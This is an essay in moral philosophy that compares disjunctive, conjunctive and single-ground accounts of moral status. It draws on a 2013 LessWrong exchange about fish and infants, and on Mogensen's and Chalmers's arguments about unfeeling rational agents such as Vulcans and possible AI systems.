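# Disjunctive and Conjunctive Accounts of Moral Value, and Which Error Is Safer to Risk

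## What moral status is and how its grounds can combine

A being has moral status (some philosophers prefer the terms "moral standing" or "moral considerability") when it matters morally for its own sake. People have moral status, unlike coffee mugs. Philosophers ask which beings have it and which features give it to them. A feature that gives a being moral status is a ground of that status. Three candidates are the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, the capacity for relationships with others, and the capacity to govern one's actions by reasons.

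An ordinary adult has all three features, so people rarely have to decide which of them matters. A newborn, an octopus or an imagined robot may have one and lack another. Such a being has moral status if each feature is enough by itself, but not if all three are required.

### Duties to a being and duties concerning it

Smashing a stranger's mug may wrong the stranger, but it cannot wrong the mug. This example comes from Schukraft (2020), in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities. *What is sentience?* makes the same distinction using a tree in a public forest. The tree stores carbon and helps keep the air breathable, so people have a reason, and sometimes a duty, not to fell it. That duty concerns the tree, but people owe it to the tree only if the tree itself has moral status.

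DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, turn this into a two-part test. A being X has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and have those obligations for X's sake. They add that X must have interests and that the obligations must rest on those interests. But Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that people could owe respect to a being whose life cannot go better or worse for it. The two-part test without that addition is the safer starting point, because a definition should not settle this argument in advance.

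The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* warns that the strength of a reason is a poor guide to moral status. A father who kills his own child may do something worse than a father who kills someone else's, yet both children have the same status. The first father had an extra reason not to kill, which came from the relationship. Reasons that belong to moral status are impartial, so they bind every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian who has never met the child. Similarly, there may be a stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit only because the human loses more by dying, and that difference alone does not give the human higher moral status.

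Full moral status is the highest moral status, and most people attribute it to adult humans. Its main component is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Nobody may kill one such being to save several others. The presumption may give way when a very large number of lives is at stake, but even then there is something to regret. Some philosophers also include a strong reason to help the being and to treat it fairly. All who have full moral status have it equally. Kant held that it was the only moral status, while many later writers allow for lesser degrees.

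### The features in dispute

A being is conscious if it has experiences of any kind. Mogensen imagines an animal fixed to the seabed whose only experience is a low, muffled, unvarying tone. There is something it is like to be this animal, so it is conscious, but nothing it experiences feels good or bad.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Fish are a likely example. When experimenters put a noxious chemical on a fish's lips, the fish behaves as animals in pain commonly do, and it does so less after a dose of morphine. DeGrazia and Millum treat this as evidence, by analogy with humans, that fish feel pain. Many authors also use "sentience" for consciousness in general. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, avoids the ambiguity by always writing either "consciousness sentience" or "affective sentience". Here, "sentience" means only affective sentience, which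 is a more popular ground for moral status than consciousness in general. *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that it is easier to derive moral claims from pleasure and pain than from neutral experience.

Sociality is harder to pin down, because it can mean a capacity or an actual relationship. A wolf has the capacity even if it has no pack. A newborn already has a relationship with its parents, and the philosopher Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises Mark Coeckelbergh's more strongly relational account, on which moral status grows through social practices. A capacity can give reasons to anyone, whereas a relationship primarily gives reasons to those in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore questions whether relational accounts are accounts of moral status at all.

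Rational agency is the capacity to govern one's actions by reflecting on reasons. Mogensen, who calls it autonomy, describes an agent named Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot. She judges what is worth doing rather than merely following impulses, gets these judgments reasonably right, knows enough about the world to choose sensibly, and acts accordingly. No one has manipulated her into holding her values. Schukraft uses a much less demanding idea of agency, the capacity for desires, plans and preferences, and admits that if crude desires are enough, even spiders seem to qualify. Here, "rational agency" means the more demanding kind.

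### Three formulas

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs with it. Being a mammal is necessary for being a whale but not sufficient, since dogs are mammals too. *What is sentience?* argues that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. It therefore has to answer environmentalists who credit plants with moral status and so deny that sentience is necessary, as well as philosophers who demand thought or self-awareness and so deny that sentience is sufficient.

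Let A stand for sentience, B for sociality and C for rational agency. The three accounts are then:

- **Disjunctive:** a being has moral status if and only if it has A or B or C.
- **Conjunctive:** a being has moral status if and only if it has A and B and C.
- **Single-ground:** a being has moral status if and only if it has A, whatever else it has or lacks.

The "or" is inclusive, so a being with two or all three of the features also passes the disjunctive test. A single-ground account can use a feature other than A, and a conjunctive account may require only two of the three.

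Since each of the three features is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations. Seven of them qualify a being for moral status under the disjunctive account, four under the single-ground account and one under the conjunctive account. Every being that passes the conjunctive test also passes the single-ground test, and every being that passes the single-ground test also passes the disjunctive test. The disjunctive and conjunctive accounts give the same result for a being with all three features or none, and different results for the other six combinations.

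Sentientism is the best-known single-ground account. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, defines it as the view that "all and only sentient individuals have moral status". DeGrazia and Millum accept it. Kant's account also has a single ground, rational agency. Among disjunctive accounts, Delon's *Agential value* allows for agency as a "sufficient and independent source" of moral status besides sentience, and credits Shelly Kagan with having explored the idea before. Mogensen defends a similar account, with welfare (having a life that can go well or badly for oneself) in place of sentience.

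Authors often call such views pluralist, but the label can mislead. Sebo's survey of theories in *Moral Circle Explosion* defines pluralism as the view that there are several kinds of moral standing, each with its own basis. For example, sentient beings might have one set of rights and rational beings another. A disjunctive account is compatible with pluralism in this sense but does not require it, because it specifies only who has moral status, not what each ground entitles a being to.

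A philosopher may also ground moral status and full moral status differently, so it matters which one a formula describes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads her, Bonnie Steinbock holds that the full strength of a being's rights depends on both consciousness and being someone's child. This is a conjunctive account of full moral status, but it is consistent with the view that consciousness alone gives a being some weaker protection.

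### Enabling conditions, thresholds and grades

The formulas sort beings into those with moral status and those without, but they do not explain why a being belongs in either group. Two philosophers can therefore agree on the sorting and disagree about the explanation. An enabling condition must be present for something else to be a ground, but it is not a ground itself. For example, if I promise to do something, the promise is my reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is not a further reason, but it is an enabling condition, because a forced promise would give me no reason to act.

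Mogensen describes a view on which consciousness enables rational agency to ground moral status, so that agency demands respect only in a conscious being. A conjunctive account that requires both consciousness and rational agency admits exactly the same beings, but it treats consciousness as contributing to moral status rather than only enabling agency to contribute. Chalmers suggests more broadly that consciousness enables the value of knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires. A defender of the disjunctive account can accommodate this by requiring consciousness as well as at least one of sentience, sociality and rational agency. Sentient beings are already conscious, so the added requirement excludes only beings that have sociality or rational agency but no experiences.

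Accounts of moral status also differ on how much of a feature a being must have. On a threshold view, all beings with enough of the feature have equal status, however much more of it some have. If the feature is the capacity to judge that something is valuable, a being that can recognise only one value, and only on rare occasions, has the same status as one that recognises hundreds. Schukraft illustrates this with the voting age: age comes in degrees, but a sixty-year-old does not get more votes than a twenty-year-old. A threshold view can still have more than one level, with a lower threshold for some status and a higher one for full status. On a graded view, a being with more of the feature has higher status.

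Someone can treat two beings unequally without holding a graded view of moral status. Sebo's example is a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse. Peter Singer, who gives equal weight to equal interests, may save the elephant because it can suffer more. Kagan, who thinks status comes in degrees, has the further reason that the elephant's suffering counts for more in itself. Both the threshold view and the graded view are compatible with any of the three formulas, though the disagreement between them is sharpest when there are several grounds to add up.

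### Five test beings

The table compares the formulas on particular cases, the last two of which come from Chalmers. A "philosophical Vulcan", named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*, consciously perceives, thinks and pursues projects such as advancing science, but never feels pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. A "philosophical zombie" is as much like a human as possible but has no experiences. The table includes two single-ground accounts because they disagree about every being except the adult. The verdicts are about whether each being has any moral status.

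| Being | Features | Disjunctive | Conjunctive | Sentience alone | Rational agency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Sentience, sociality, rational agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn | Sentience, sociality | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Solitary octopus | Sentience | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Conscious reasoner without feelings (Vulcan) | Rational agency, perhaps sociality | Yes | No | No | Yes |
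| Reasoner without any experience (zombie) | Rational agency, perhaps sociality | Yes, unless consciousness is an enabling condition | No | No | Yes, unless consciousness is an enabling condition |

Some of these entries depend on assumptions. The octopus's entries assume that it is sentient and that, though intelligent, it cannot reflect on reasons. The newborn gets a "no" in two columns only if rational agency has to be present already. Some philosophers also count the capacity to develop it, which would change both entries to "yes". The zombie may be impossible, since Mogensen takes seriously several arguments that nothing could be rational in the required way without consciousness. The newborn and the octopus receive the same verdicts throughout, although the newborn is social and the octopus is deeply asocial. Their verdicts would differ if sociality were the only ground, or if sentience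 and sociality were required together.

If a being lacks moral status, nobody has duties to it, but people can still have strict duties concerning it, including a duty not to treat it cruelly. Kant thought that people should not be cruel to animals because cruelty might make people treat one another worse. But if an animal lacks moral status, its suffering does not give anyone a reason to stop for the animal's own sake.

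### Where the accounts agree

Almost nobody denies moral status to a being that is both sentient and an agent. Schukraft considers it almost certain that all such beings have moral status, "just slightly more controversial" that sentience alone is enough, and more controversial still that agency alone is enough. DeGrazia and Millum take the moral status of persons as an axiom because it is part of every ethical theory that commands respect today. The dispute is therefore about beings with only some of the features, such as those in the lower four rows of the table.

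The agreement is firmest when agency is defined demandingly. On Schukraft's thin definition, a dog with desires is a sentient agent, but Kant would have denied that a dog has moral status. The full conjunctive formula also departs from the consensus in the case of a sentient, rational creature with no capacity for relationships. The creature fails the test because it lacks B, though few people would deny that torturing it wrongs it. A conjunctive account that requires only sentience and rational agency avoids this result.

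Defenders of many kinds of accounts can accept that sentience and agency are together enough for moral status, since if either feature is enough alone, then both are enough. So none of this is evidence for the conjunctive account, which also claims that both features are necessary.

The same caution applies to David Boonin's work on abortion. Boonin argues that a being has full moral status if it has both a future like ours and conscious desires that can be satisfied only if that future is preserved. A two-year-old who wants avocado tomorrow meets both conditions, but an early fetus fails the second because it has no desires. Since Boonin claims only that the two conditions are jointly sufficient, a being that fails one might still have full moral status on some other ground. Joel Feinberg's combination view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is properly conjunctive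 because it makes having both sophisticated intellectual and sophisticated emotional capacities necessary and sufficient for full moral status.

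## The 2013 exchange that raised the question

In June 2013 Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded Rethink Priorities, published a post about vegetarian advertising on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and ethics. In the comments Rob Bensinger, writing as RobbBB, and Qiaochu Yuan argued over whether animal suffering matters at all. Bensinger eventually called his view of moral value relatively disjunctive and Yuan's relatively conjunctive, and added that it was better to err in the disjunctive direction.

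Wildeford estimated the cost of sparing animals a year of suffering on factory farms through leaflets and online ads. For the simplest calculation, Wildeford assumed that a dollar buys five leaflets, that one reader in fifty turns vegetarian for three years, and that each of those years saves about 255 animals. That came to less than two cents per year of suffering. A fuller calculation gave a range from $0.02 to $65.92, but Wildeford was sceptical even of that, partly because the surveys behind it had no control groups.

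Of the 255 animals, 225 were fish. The calculation counted a full year of life for each fish but only 42 days for each meat chicken, so fish made up about 98% of the animal time saved. If fish do not matter, the cost in the simple calculation rises from under two cents to about sixty. If no farmed animal matters, the leaflets do no good for the animals' own sake, however cheap they are. Wildeford assumed that animal welfare matters and warned readers who disagreed that they would find the post less relevant.

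### Yuan's criterion

Yuan did disagree, at least about fish and most other animals. Yuan held that a being matters morally if it could, in principle, take part in human society. Yuan used "human" to mean "potential friend" rather than a member of the biological species, and thought that sufficiently intelligent AI, or descendants of ours who were no longer biologically human, could qualify. Yuan thought dolphins might qualify too, but fish did not.

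Bensinger objected that some people are so antisocial or inept that they cannot function in society, and it is still wrong to torture them. Yuan had added "in principle" to deal with such cases. A person in a coma cannot be anyone's friend at the moment, but would be awake and talking if things had gone slightly differently, whereas a fish could not join human society even if things had gone very differently.

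The criterion is whether a being could socialise with us, which is narrower than sociality in general. Bensinger objected that many fish have societies of their own. Yuan doubted that any fish has a society in a meaningful sense. Bensinger said he meant only a stable, cooperative group, and asked what was so special about human societies. He also imagined an intensely social alien species that found human company unbearably grating, and asked whether that would entitle us to torture them. Yuan replied that we could still trade with the aliens if they were intelligent enough. Bensinger answered that torturing them would be wrong even if trade were impossible.

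He then described two human civilisations, each harmonious within itself, whose customs rule out any fruitful contact between them. Yuan thought the criterion covered this case, because anyone born in one civilisation could have grown up in the other. He called this the "psychological unity of mankind", the idea that all humans share the same basic mental design. Bensinger answered that sentient beings also have something in common, though less. Someone more parochial than Yuan could say that humanity is too mixed a group, and care only about people with a certain personality, culture or ideology. Bensinger wanted a reason to stop at one degree of likeness and not another.

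Yuan's criterion may not be conjunctive. Taken at face value, it has a single ground, the capacity for friendship. Bensinger called it conjunctive because, on Yuan's view, suffering matters only in a being that could also socialise with us. That fits two other readings: sentience and sociality might both be grounds, neither sufficient alone, or sociality might be an enabling condition that lets suffering count. A suffering fish fails the criterion on all three readings. A friendly reasoner with no feelings, such as Chalmers's Vulcan, passes only on the first. Yuan's remark about intelligent AI fits all three, since Yuan did not say whether the AI would have feelings.

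### The fish with a prosthesis

Bensinger argued that the words "in principle" covered more than Yuan wanted. In principle, someone could fit a fish with a neural prosthesis that let it socialise productively with humans. So a fish would be a potential friend in much the same sense as the patient in a coma, who also needs an intervention before a friendship can begin.

Bensinger suspected that people resist this conclusion because they think in prototypes. They picture a typical fish as dim and a typical human as bright, so they treat a clever fish or a severely impaired human as a departure from what the species is meant to be. This is close to Aristotle's idea that each kind of thing has a proper function. Bensinger thought it a fragile basis for ethics, because the boundaries between species are already fuzzy and genetic technology will probably make them fuzzier.

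Yuan replied that most fish do not have complicated enough minds for such a prosthesis to work, whereas dolphins might, and that this might be a reason to care about dolphins. The reply has some force, because if the device had to do nearly all of the thinking, it is doubtful that the fish would be the one making friends. But the reply also makes a being's moral status depend on how much it would have to change, which Bensinger found arbitrary. Suppose that two creatures suffer equally and that neither will ever receive the technology. It would be strange if torturing one were acceptable and torturing the other intolerable because the second was closer to an upgrade.

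### The infant and the stranger to human development

As Bensinger understood Yuan's criterion, torturing a newborn is wrong only because the baby could later become someone's business partner or confidant. Bensinger gave deliberately trivial examples, in which the baby might some day sell him staplers, share secrets with him or get him a job at a chain restaurant. If a congenital disease made it certain that the baby would die young, the criterion would have to rely on what the baby could have done had it been healthy.

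Bensinger countered this with a thought experiment. Imagine someone raised in a bubble who meets an infant and knows everything about its body and mind, except that it is human and that such creatures tend to develop into intelligent, social adults. He thought this person would feel much the same sympathy as we do and would already have plenty of reason not to torture the infant. Learning about human development might add more reasons, perhaps better ones, but the first reasons would not depend on it. They would apply equally to an animal whose mind resembles an infant's and never develops further.

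As a general argument, this has a gap. The infant still has a future, even though the person in the bubble does not know about it. A defender of potential friendship could say that the potential grounds the infant's moral status whether or not anyone is aware of it, just as a mushroom is poisonous to people who have never heard of poison. The thought experiment shows that our sympathy does not depend on a belief about potential, but it does not show that moral status is independent of potential.

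Yuan could not easily use this reply, however, because Yuan's criterion was meant to describe what Yuan's intuitions respond to. In the terms Yuan borrowed from psychology, moral intuitions come from System 1 (fast, automatic judgement), and System 2 (slow, deliberate reasoning) can only try to explain them. Yuan's System 1 produced concern for humans in comas but not for fish. If it also produces concern for infants without relying on any theory of how they develop, then potential friendship does not fully describe what Yuan's intuitions respond to.

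Another of Bensinger's cases involves people without even the potential to develop adult minds. Suppose that humanity had always been divided into castes, and that the members of one caste kept the minds of infants all their lives and could never be friends with the others. Bensinger took Yuan to hold that a being has either roughly all the rights or none of them, which would give this caste either the same standing as everyone else or no standing at all. Neither answer seemed right to him, and he used the case to argue for a graded view. He added that if status comes in degrees, it is hard to believe that the scale stops just above the cleverest and most sensitive non-human animal rather than tailing off gradually.

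### Caregiving as a separate relationship

Bensinger explained these cases by saying that people have several kinds of moral response, which different things trigger. Ideas of reciprocity, fairness and authority may make sense only between beings with roughly adult minds. Applying them to a chicken probably means imagining the chicken to be more like a person than it is. Concern about suffering makes sense even for beings with much simpler minds. He distinguished relationships of friendship, kinship, alliance and collaboration from "partly autonomous relationships of caregiving that presuppose quite different faculties".

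By saying "partly", Bensinger left room for care to have something to do with cooperation, and he was willing to grant that humans may have evolved sympathy for animals only as a by-product of traits that helped them cooperate with one another. He thought this history would not discredit the sympathy unless someone showed that it rests on a false belief about animals, as feelings about ghosts rest on the false belief that ghosts exist. The obvious candidate is the belief that animals can suffer, but Bensinger had not seen anyone in the discussion argue that this belief is false. His opponents had said that if animals do suffer, it does not matter.

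Yuan called the remark about caregiving a good point and promised to think about it. The remark is the most important step in Bensinger's case because it offers a positive reason to believe in more than one ground. The fish and infant examples only count against Yuan's criterion, and a person could replace that criterion with sentience alone. The caregiving argument keeps friendship and cooperation as sources of moral claims and adds another. But it rests on human psychology, which can't by itself rule out that people have two separate kinds of response to a single morally important feature, or that one of the responses is a mistake.

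### Does the complexity of value favour a complex criterion?

Yuan's more general complaint was that criteria such as "everything that feels pain matters" are too simple. Many LessWrong users hold that human values are complex, meaning that no short principle captures everything people care about. Yuan saw no good reason to expect a rule about pain to do better than a complicated set of conditions that matched Yuan's intuitions on reflection.

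Bensinger accepted that value is complex but denied that this favors the more complicated theory. He argued that complexity is a reason to be less confident in every theory, since all of them may be too simple. We can also know that value is complex without knowing how. And when two theories fit the same evidence, the more detailed one will usually contain more errors, because it makes more claims that could be false. He compared ethics to weather forecasting. Forecasters know that storms are complex, but they still do well to start with a simple model and add detail where it fails.

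One commenter replied that if value is certainly complex, a simple theory is certainly wrong, while a complex theory is only probably wrong. Bensinger agreed that this would refute a simple theory presented as the final truth, but he was defending simple theories as first approximations, since we learn less when a first guess with arbitrary complications fails. Yuan denied having argued that complexity alone makes a theory more likely to be true. He said the extra conditions were justified because they fit his intuitions better.

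This brought the two back to their intuitions, on which they could not agree. Yuan held that a moral rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes fails, and distrusted anyone who claimed to have one that never fails in strange cases. Bensinger said the same is true in science, where Newton's physics remains a good approximation for objects that are large and slow enough. But he objected that Yuan's rule almost always gave the intuitively wrong answer, and that where it gave the right one, as with ordinary human suffering, other rules did too. "Your intuition, not mine," Yuan answered, adding that morality has nothing like an experiment whose result would settle the matter for both sides.

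Bensinger made the better argument about complexity, but complexity does not favour his side of the main dispute either. "Sentience or sociality or rational agency" is as complicated as "sentience and sociality and rational agency", because each formula makes one claim about each of the three features and so could be wrong in as many places. Bensinger came to think that he and Yuan had misdescribed their positions by treating his as the simple one. He thought Yuan was the one oversimplifying, by trusting intuitions about friends and equals and dismissing those about suffering without giving a reason to think the latter illegitimate.

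### The claim about the safer error

Bensinger closed the comment about caregiving by saying that both of them thought moral value was extremely complicated, but that they disagreed about whether it was relatively disjunctive or relatively conjunctive. The word "relatively" allows for mixed views, such as one on which suffering counts by itself but friendship counts only between beings that can also reason. He invited arguments for the conjunctive side and added that, in so far as we are likely to be wrong, it is important that we "err on the side of privileging disjunctivity".

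He gave no argument for this. His cases about fish and infants bear on whether the disjunctive account is true, which is a separate question from whether it is safer to act on. To show that it is safer, he would have needed to say how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does, and he addressed neither in the comment. A commenter called "hen" soon denied that the disjunctive rule is safer, arguing that it could lead people to rank one another unequally.

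Bensinger also did not say what privileging disjunctivity involves. It could mean believing the disjunctive account unless someone refutes it. It could also mean treating a being as if it had moral status whenever it has any one of the features, while remaining undecided about which account is right. Someone who finds Yuan's criterion more plausible could still adopt that policy as a precaution.

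## The case for several independent grounds

Bensinger's point that caregiving and friendship presuppose different faculties resembles a distinction that Quinn (1984) drew almost thirty years earlier, in *Abortion*, between a morality of humanity and a morality of respect. The essay challenged an assumption that Quinn found on both sides of the abortion debate, that abortion hardly matters morally until the fetus is a human being. The distinction has since been used outside that debate, in an argument for a disjunctive account of moral status.

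"Humanity" here means being humane. Under the morality of humanity, as Mogensen explains it, we should promote the welfare of any being that has one, human or not. The morality of respect limits what we may do to beings that can govern their own lives, even when they do so badly. Hiding cigarettes from an adult who keeps smoking and understands the risks might be humane, but it would not be respectful. Most adults come under both moralities, while many animals come under the morality of humanity alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Quinn's "rights of humanity" more narrowly, as rights that hold within a human community. The argument for several grounds needs the wider reading because it has to include animals.

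Each morality leaves something out on its own. Garthoff's *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect* describes a "ghastly inference" that Kantians who base moral status on reason risk having to accept, namely that animals are mere things, to use as we use timber and coal. If the morality of humanity were the only one, running a competent adult's life for her own good would not be wrong in itself, provided that it worked.

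Still, two kinds of duty do not prove that there are two independent grounds. Self-government might create extra duties only towards beings that already matter because they have a welfare. To show that self-government is an independent ground, a defender of the disjunctive account needs an example of a being that governs itself and can be wronged but has no welfare.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's candidate is Artemis, the alien or robot with rational agency in the demanding sense, which he calls autonomy. He claims only that the conditions she meets are enough for autonomy, so someone who thinks that people can also act autonomously when passion moves them against their better judgment can still agree that Artemis is autonomous. Her description does not mention affect, which covers emotions, moods and bodily feelings such as pains and itches.

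The argument has three premises:

1. A being's life can go well or badly for it only if it is capable of affect.
2. A being can be autonomous without being capable of affect.
3. An autonomous being can be wronged even if its life cannot go well or badly for it.

If all three are true, there could be an Artemis who has moral status but no welfare. Welfare cannot explain her status, so her autonomy must. A mouse has welfare but presumably no autonomy, so if it has moral status too, there are at least two grounds for moral status.

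### Does welfare require affect?

On most theories, welfare depends at least partly on feeling. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Other philosophers identify welfare with happiness, which surely involves feeling something. On value-fulfilment theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they value, and defenders of these theories usually describe valuing as partly emotional.

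Desire theories are harder to place because "desire" has two senses. People can be said to desire whatever they act to bring about, or only what can stir some positive feeling in them. Mogensen thinks a theory of welfare needs the second sense, and borrows an argument from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. People sometimes do things purely because they think they ought to, with no positive feeling about it. Intuitively, they are acting against their own interests. That would be hard to explain if getting whatever they aim at were automatically good for them.

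Many of these theorists think that what is good for someone must appeal to her in some way. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd 2024) quotes Peter Railton, who called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Nothing appeals to Artemis, so nothing seems to be good for her.

Dale Dorsey accepts that a person's good must engage her but denies that this requires feeling. He imagines Stan, a burnt-out city lawyer who judges that he would be better off in a small town near his family and friends, although he feels nothing at the prospect. Dorsey says that Stan still values small-town life. Mogensen replies that Stan has a positive emotional disposition that the burn-out is masking. To test this, he imagines a second Stan, who thrives in the city and sincerely believes that the small town would be best for him, but becomes glum and listless whenever he visits.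 Mogensen thinks that this Stan is wrong about his own good. That seems right, but the second Stan has feelings that count against the move. Artemis has no feelings on either side, so we can infer less about her from his case.

The main opponents of the premise are objective-list theorists, who hold that some things are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. Many items on their lists involve feeling, such as loving relationships and the enjoyment of beauty. Even achievement may require feeling, if achievement takes effort and effort is unpleasant. Other items do not obviously involve feeling, but Mogensen argues that Artemis might lack these too. If fulfilling one's nature is good only for living things, it is not good for a robot. If knowledge requires outright belief, an agent who only assigns probabilities has none. And if the good of autonomy means independence of mind, Artemis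 might lack it because she concludes on reflection that she should defer to others about which projects to pursue.

The argument needs only one possible agent without a welfare, so Mogensen can define Artemis this way. The reply about knowledge is still weak, because anyone who thinks knowledge is good for its possessor will probably say the same of well-founded confidence, and Mogensen allows that there may be some such good. He also concedes that a few theorists count rational self-government as good for a person. Those theorists must reject the first premise, because on their view every version of Artemis has a welfare.

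These theorists can still agree that Artemis has moral status. They will say she has it because of her welfare, so they can keep welfare as the only ground. But they cannot say sentience is the only ground, since Artemis feels nothing.

### Can an agent without feelings be moved to act?

One doubt about the second premise goes back to Hume, who thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Chalmers cites a similar worry from Kant, who suggests in his lectures on metaphysics that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them".

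Mogensen answers with a case from Quinn's later work. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He does not enjoy doing it and does not think any good will come of it. The disposition explains his behaviour but does not make it sensible. Quinn thought the man lacks the belief that he is heading towards something good. Declan Smithies thinks he lacks a feeling of desire. Mogensen holds that either would do. Artemis has beliefs about what is good, so her actions make sense without feelings.

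Some philosophers hold that emotions are judgments of value, but they usually count only certain judgments as emotions, for example those that are hasty and dogmatic, or those about things that matter to us and lie beyond our control. On these accounts, Artemis can make calm judgments of value without having emotions.

Chalmers also cites neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that different brain systems produce them, so either can occur without the other. This supports the idea that motivation can sometimes occur without affect. It does not show that a creature with no capacity for affect could be motivated, because the brains studied have both systems. For that further claim, Chalmers argues that there is no obvious reason why this should be impossible.

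### The vegan's stew

Suppose your housemate is a vegan, and you slip meat into her lentil stew, in amounts too small for her to detect, because you are worried about her health. Your worry may be justified, but you still wrong her. Mogensen uses such cases to argue that some of our duties to others come from respect for their authority over their own lives and not from concern for their welfare.

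An opponent could reply that respecting someone's autonomy just means respecting her view of what would make her own life go best. If Artemis were well informed, she would know that nothing makes her life go better or worse, so she would have no such view to respect. Mogensen answers with a variant of the housemate case, in which your housemate avoids meat for moral reasons and you add it to her food because she needs more protein to look after her ailing mother. Neither of you is acting for her benefit, but what you do is still wrong.

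A strict welfarist, who thinks that all moral reasons are reasons to promote welfare, rejects the argument at this point. They can say that secretly serving someone meat is wrong because people live worse when they cannot trust those who cook for them. Mogensen does not try to refute this view, but assumes that at least some duties of respect do not reduce to duties about welfare.

DeGrazia and Millum, who hold that only beings with interests have moral status, need not go so far. They can agree that you wrong your housemate and that the wrong has nothing to do with her welfare. But she does have a welfare, and having one might be what entitles her to respect. In the terms introduced earlier, welfare might be an enabling condition for duties of respect. The stew case cannot rule this out, because only a case in which the victim has no welfare could.

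### Killing Vulcans for a hamster's treat

Chalmers's unfeeling Vulcans provide such a case if the first premise is true. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel. He also thinks no one should kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, because a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. But if only beings with a welfare have moral status, then in Mogensen's example it would be permissible to kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a huckleberry, because the hamster would benefit and the Vulcans would lose nothing. Mogensen agrees with Chalmers that this is very hard to accept.

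He then argues that autonomy best explains what is wrong with the killings, because it also helps explain why it is wrong to kill ordinary people. Killing a person against her wishes is seriously wrong even if it is painless and her prospects are so bad that living longer would not increase her lifetime welfare. Killing someone old or depressed also seems no less wrong than killing someone young or happy, although the young and happy usually have more to lose. The victim's authority over her own life explains these judgments better than lost welfare does, and a Vulcan has the same authority.

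Chalmers instead thinks that consciousness gives Vulcans their status. Mogensen replies that his animal on the seabed is also conscious but has only slight status at most, so something else about the Vulcans must matter. Smithies suggests that killing Vulcans may be wrong only because other beings value them. But Mogensen's intuition stays the same even if we suppose that no sentient being in their world values them.

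Chalmers also argues from humans whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as other people do, it is odd that removing the last trace of feeling should make such a large difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wider one, which Chalmers finds monstrous. A sentientist with a threshold view can protect these humans by replying that any capacity for feeling is enough, but still has to explain why so small a capacity should make the difference between a person and a thing.

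Not everyone shares the intuition about Vulcans. DeGrazia considers angels who do what is right because it is right, but feel nothing when they succeed or fail. He thinks nothing is at stake for them, so they have no moral status. Shepherd finds this "somewhat compelling", since such an angel might be just a remarkable problem-solving machine that we could switch off. But he is also drawn to Chalmers's verdict, and the longer he considers Vulcans, the less sure he is that moral status requires feelings.

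The intuition deserves caution because it is difficult to picture a scientist pursuing her life's work without picturing her disappointment when someone stops her, and a Vulcan would not be disappointed. Mogensen's argument is stronger than the intuition alone because it also draws on judgments about killing ordinary people. But those people have feelings, so the same reply applies to these judgments as to the stew case. A reader who does not share the intuition about Vulcans can accept everything Mogensen says about killing people and still deny that autonomy is enough by itself.

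Mogensen thinks beings like Artemis could soon exist. If emotion depends on sensing one's own body, as several theories in neuroscience suggest, the first conscious AI systems might reason and plan without feeling any emotion. It would then matter in practice whether they had a welfare as well as autonomy, because welfare and autonomy seem to give a being different claims on us. A stranger who needs money for food has some claim on our help, but one who wants money to give to a church does not, even if the church matters more to her than food. So we might owe Artemis non-interference without owing her much help with her projects.

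### Agency as a second source of moral status

Mogensen sets a high bar for agency, but Shelly Kagan sets a much lower one in *How to Count Animals, more or less*. As Sebo (2019) explains in a review of the book, Kagan holds that a being matters for its own sake if it can either feel pleasure and pain or set and pursue goals. Kagan reserves the word "person" for advanced agents, so much simpler creatures can qualify as agents.

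Delon develops this idea differently from Mogensen. He accepts that all and only beings with a welfare have moral status, but denies that welfare requires feelings. Some things are good for an agent because they advance its aims, and others because they involve exercising its agency, as planning, exploring and playing do. An agent that feels nothing therefore has interests that others can promote or frustrate. So we might be able to decide whether insects matter by asking whether they are agents, without first settling whether they are sentient.

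Delon and Mogensen both conclude that a being without feelings can have moral status, but their arguments cannot be combined. Mogensen starts from the premise that welfare requires affect. Delon rejects that premise and holds that moral status requires welfare, which Mogensen denies. Delon's account is also disjunctive in a weaker sense, because sentience and agency are each enough for moral status only by giving a being a welfare. One could fairly call this a single-ground account, with welfare as the ground and two ways of having it.

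One advantage of Delon's route is that every being with moral status has interests, as DeGrazia and Millum require. The difficulty is saying which aims count. The man who turns on radios has an aim in a thin sense, but it is hard to believe that his life goes better each time he turns one on. If this kind of success does not benefit a human being, it probably would not benefit a simple robot. Exploring and playing are more plausible examples of aims that count, but they are also harder to imagine without any feeling.

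### Actual relationships

The third candidate, sociality, raises a problem that the other two do not, because a being cannot be in a relationship alone. Some accounts, such as Kittay's, require an actual relationship, and for Kittay being someone's child is enough. Since every human being is somebody's child, Kittay's account protects people whose cognitive impairments are so severe that they will never reason about what to do, whom rational agency leaves out.

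Nel Noddings's early work on the ethics of care also starts from actual relationships. In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) describes her view as holding that a being has a claim on someone who cares for it only if it does or would respond to that care. Metz objects that this leaves out people with advanced Alzheimer's disease who cannot respond, as well as distant starving strangers whom we could easily rescue. Accounts that require membership in a community have a similar problem with hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement, who still have moral status even though they have lost their relationships.

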